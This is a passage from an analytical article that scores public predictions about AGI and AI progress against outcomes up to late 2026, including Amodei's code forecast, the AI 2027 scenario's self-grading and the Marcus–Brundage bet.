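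| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | – | Met in software only | Missed |
| Marcus: no system does more than 4 of 10 set tasks | End of 2025 | Met | – | – |
| Amodei: a model seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Met | – | – |
| Amodei: powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Pending | – | Pending |
| *AI 2027*: automated coding, then superintelligence | End of 2027 | Pending, behind pace | – | – |
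| Aschenbrenner: AI does a researcher's job, or all remote work | End of 2027 | Pending | Pending | – |
| Brundage: AI can do 8 of the 10 set tasks | End of 2027 | Pending | – | – |
| Cankaya: AGI transforms how companies operate | 2027 | – | – | Pending |
| Altman: AGI, which does 95% of marketing work | About 2028 | Pending | – | Pending |
| Legg: 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Pending | – | – |
| Huang: AI does well on every human test | 2029 | Pending, on track | – | – |
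| Kurzweil: AGI | 2029 | Pending | – | – |
| Goertzel: superintelligent AGI | 2032 | Pending | – | – |
| Son: AI ten times as intelligent as humanity | 2033 | Too vague | – | – |

### Deadlines that have passed

Shapiro's prediction is the clearest miss. Even OpenAI's o1 model, whose full version came out three months after his deadline, had a time horizon of only 40 minutes. If all general-purpose chatbots count as AGI, then AGI existed by his deadline, but it also existed when he made the prediction.

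Musk's prediction is harder to score because he never defined "smarter", but it is fair to call it missed on any ordinary reading of the word. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which checks public predictions, lists it as missed. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" and says AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. By the end of 2025, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in October of that year it failed almost all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

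At Davos in January 2026, Musk moved his date for AI smarter than any single human to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. That was 11 to 23 months away, compared with 20 months when he made his April 2024 prediction. He also moved his date for AI smarter than all of humanity from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his June 2026 claim that "money will stop being relevant at some point in the future", which has no deadline.

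Altman qualified his forecast about agents with "may", so strictly it could not fail. Without that word, it was right about programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But agents that shop or book trips attracted few users, and a checkout tool that OpenAI tested with Walmart had disappointing results, according to Observer (2026). The prediction that agents would materially change companies' output failed, since about nine in ten executives later reported no effect on productivity.

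Amodei predicted in 2023 that a model would seem well educated in an hour's conversation, and this came true. The best formal test lasted only five minutes, but by August 2026 models could discuss most subjects at the level of a graduate. His prediction was only about how a model would seem in conversation, which is a much easier standard to meet than Musk's or Shapiro's.

The modest forecasts that *Fortune*'s newsletter collected from investors for 2024 were more accurate than most of these. Ebrahimi expected some startups to sell for a fraction of their high valuations. In March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the models of Inflection, a startup valued at $4 billion, and hired most of its staff. Luo expected more than $200 billion of spending on AI infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on capital investments that year,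 though not all of it was for AI.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That put the deadlines at September 2025 and March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant.

If he meant code across the whole software industry, the first forecast was wrong. In April 2025 the chief executives of Google and Microsoft said AI wrote roughly 30% of their companies' code, and most other firms had less access to the best tools and less skill in using them. Even Google and Microsoft would have had to triple their share in five months to meet the forecast.

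If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, he was about right. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Three months later Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Observer reports. That was two months ahead of the second deadline. Amodei seems to have predicted Anthropic's progress well but wrongly expected everyone else to move at the same speed.

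Whether the prediction came true also depends on what "90%" measures. AI can write most of a company's code without its programmers writing any less. Anthropic's programmers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they had still typed as many lines by hand as before, AI would have written the other 87.5%.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. Amodei said in his 2025 talk that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions. At Davos in January 2026 he went further and projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, which means by January 2027. People were still involved in 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October, so his projection will probably prove wrong there.

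### *AI 2027*

Five researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, then takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

AI 2027 was a detailed scenario, not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the five who wrote it, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, although a vaguer one is more likely to come true. Its dates matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, while Lifland expected AI that could outperform the best programmers in 2030. If coding is not automated in 2027, the scenario will be wrong, but neither man's own forecast will be.

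In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the forecast pace, so 50% means that a change took twice as long as forecast.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
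| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and it took six months to reach $500 billion instead of the forecast two. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, and computing power was mostly on schedule. AI was speeding up research much less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the researchers now thought they had overestimated how much it helped at the start.

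The forecasters estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They averaged the scores by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. Their choice of the less flattering method makes their self-assessment more credible. They were more generous to themselves about time horizons, where progress matched a corrected version of their model but was only two-thirds as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

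They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. The race between companies was closer than they had imagined, with the leader at most about two months ahead instead of three to nine months.

In the scenario, automated coding begins about 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after about 33. At 65% of that pace, they would take about 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. The researchers expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

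Within two months of this revision, the researchers moved their dates earlier, though many articles don't mention it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

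In August AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of about 75%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result had been disappointing. It conceded that the scenario's section on China had been largely wrong, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. Its largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used.

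The August update also describes a simple way to forecast automated coding. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where u is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months and that automation would require a u of 20. On those estimates, u − 1 has to double 4.25 times to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But these surveys rely on programmers' own estimates of their speed, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

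The researchers' forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a missed date will not count against them if a government or company deliberately slows development. This is a reasonable way to study technology, but it makes the forecasts harder to score and less useful to businesses, which have to plan for slowdowns too.

The leading company's value has come much closer to the scenario's predictions for late 2026 than AI's measured ability has. The scenario put that company's value at $2.5 trillion, and Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion at its share price on 4 December. The researchers' model of the scenario implied an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours even at a 50% success rate, although METR measured it on a newer set of tasks.

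### Forecasts still open

Huang's forecast is the furthest ahead of schedule. At a conference in late 2023, he made a version that was easier to meet, defining AGI as software that passes tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level and expecting it within five years (HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* recalls the definition). AI arguably meets that standard already. It does not yet do well on every test, which his 2024 version requires by March 2029. The AGI Society's list of Astra results includes 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

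Amodei gave "as early as 2026" only as the earliest plausible date for powerful AI, so his prediction will not be wrong if the year ends without it. AI already matches his description in mathematics, where it has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. It still falls well short in working alone, failing more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In January 2026 he estimated that powerful AI was one to two years away, which moved the earliest date to 2027.

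*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction rated wrong was that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. They have instead stayed only some months behind the best private models, which weakens the part of his argument that depends on America keeping a long lead over China.

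His prediction of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved under both of his definitions. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the 13 months to November 2026, and another 13 months remain until the end of 2027. A similar gain in that time would raise the score to about 80%, which is still short of all remote work. His forecast of rapid deployment has less time, because capable agents must exist before firms can adopt them, and both must happen by the end of 2027.

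No one will be able to call Legg's forecast right or wrong, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2023 he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Legg will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, while someone who said 5% would score 0.0025 if it doesn't and 0.9025 if it does. Legg does deserve some credit for having kept much the same date since 2009.

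Altman's date of about 2028 is also pending, though he has changed what he predicts. In late 2025 he told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if models could not do things by 2030 "that we ourselves cannot do". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman expected discoveries that humans could not make on their own to become plausible in another couple of years. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem came within a year. But a system could make such discoveries without being able to do most economically valuable work, so the proof does not fulfil his forecast of AGI.

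### The sceptics' record

Sceptics were most clearly wrong when they said that progress had stalled. According to R&D World, Marcus argued in an October 2025 talk that adding data and computing power had begun to yield smaller improvements in models. This was partly true of pre-training, but the longest time horizon rose more than tenfold in the year to September 2026.

Skeptics were more accurate about whether AI could do complete, open-ended tasks. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

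When the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Astra scored far higher less than six months later, which by Chollet's standard was real progress towards AGI.

Some sceptical positions cannot be scored. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in early 2026, that success on benchmarks, or even correct solutions to open mathematical problems, is not enough evidence of general intelligence. They may be right, but their claim is about what intelligence is and implies no date. LeCun's view that human-level AI is at least a decade away does imply a date, which has not yet arrived.

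Optimists were also wrong about when AI would do specific tasks, though by a smaller margin. In 2024 the AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. OpenAI's models solved one about nine months after his deadline. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had expected this to take until about 2050.

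### The Marcus–Brundage wager

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They left out physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result would not depend on robots.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write an accurate obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
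| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| Best in the world | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident to expect to come out ahead. But both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

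The day Astra came out, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, from the news aggregator 0dev, reported that he later credited Astra with one or two. Neither count settles the bet, because an agreed panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it.

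AI looks closest to passing the bet's tasks on video games and mathematics. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. It also put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, but the mathematics task requires this for 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. The bet also requires AI to produce bug-free code reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some easily checked programming projects that would take a person years, but will reach 90% reliability only on projects that would take hours or days.

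Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, not AGI. The arithmetic supports this, since Brundage needs two of the four hardest tasks even if AI can do all six of the easier ones. Checking proofs will probably be one of the two, so the other must be writing a prize-quality book or screenplay or making a Nobel-quality discovery, with little human help. The judges could count a proof as important as the one for Navier–Stokes as such a discovery. Otherwise, Brundage might lose even if AI could do most office work by the deadline.

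### Which way the errors ran

Optimists most often overestimated deployment and economic effects. Amodei's prediction about code was nearly right for his own company but wrong for the industry. Altman was right about programmers but wrong about companies' output. Little's prediction of massive disruption for nearly everyone by the end of 2024 was the furthest off, because he assumed that a capable model would change people's lives almost immediately. In September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that even declarations that AGI had arrived had made little impression on investors.

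AI companies' revenue is an important exception. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest of forecasts for 2025. Respondents slightly overestimated the models, expecting a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified when the result was 81%, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Those companies are still too small a part of the economy for their revenue to contradict AI's weak overall effect on it.

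Predictions that AI would broadly surpass humans, such as Musk's and Shapiro's, gave dates that were too early. But AI often reached milestones on tests and in mathematics sooner than most AI researchers and some sceptics had predicted. Sceptics were more accurate about deployment, which they expected to take firms years.

These forecasts are not a fair sample, because people remember and grade the boldest ones. AI Forecast Ledger lists only one hit among its five settled predictions, which it chose for their prominence. The annual State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them itself. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Only about half were fully correct, even though the report picks events that seem plausible within a year, which is far easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

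Forecasters responded differently as their dates approached. Between 2024 and early 2026, Musk and Amodei kept moving their dates back, so the predicted event stayed one or two years away. Legg and Kurzweil kept the same year. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, each time giving the measurements that had prompted the change. Brockman changed his position fastest. In the spring of 2026 he said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and in September he said AGI had arrived.

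*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the broader panels of experts and superforecasters also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Most forecasters who published reasons for changing their forecasts that year cited faster progress in coding and other measured abilities, not new evidence that AI was transforming ordinary firms.
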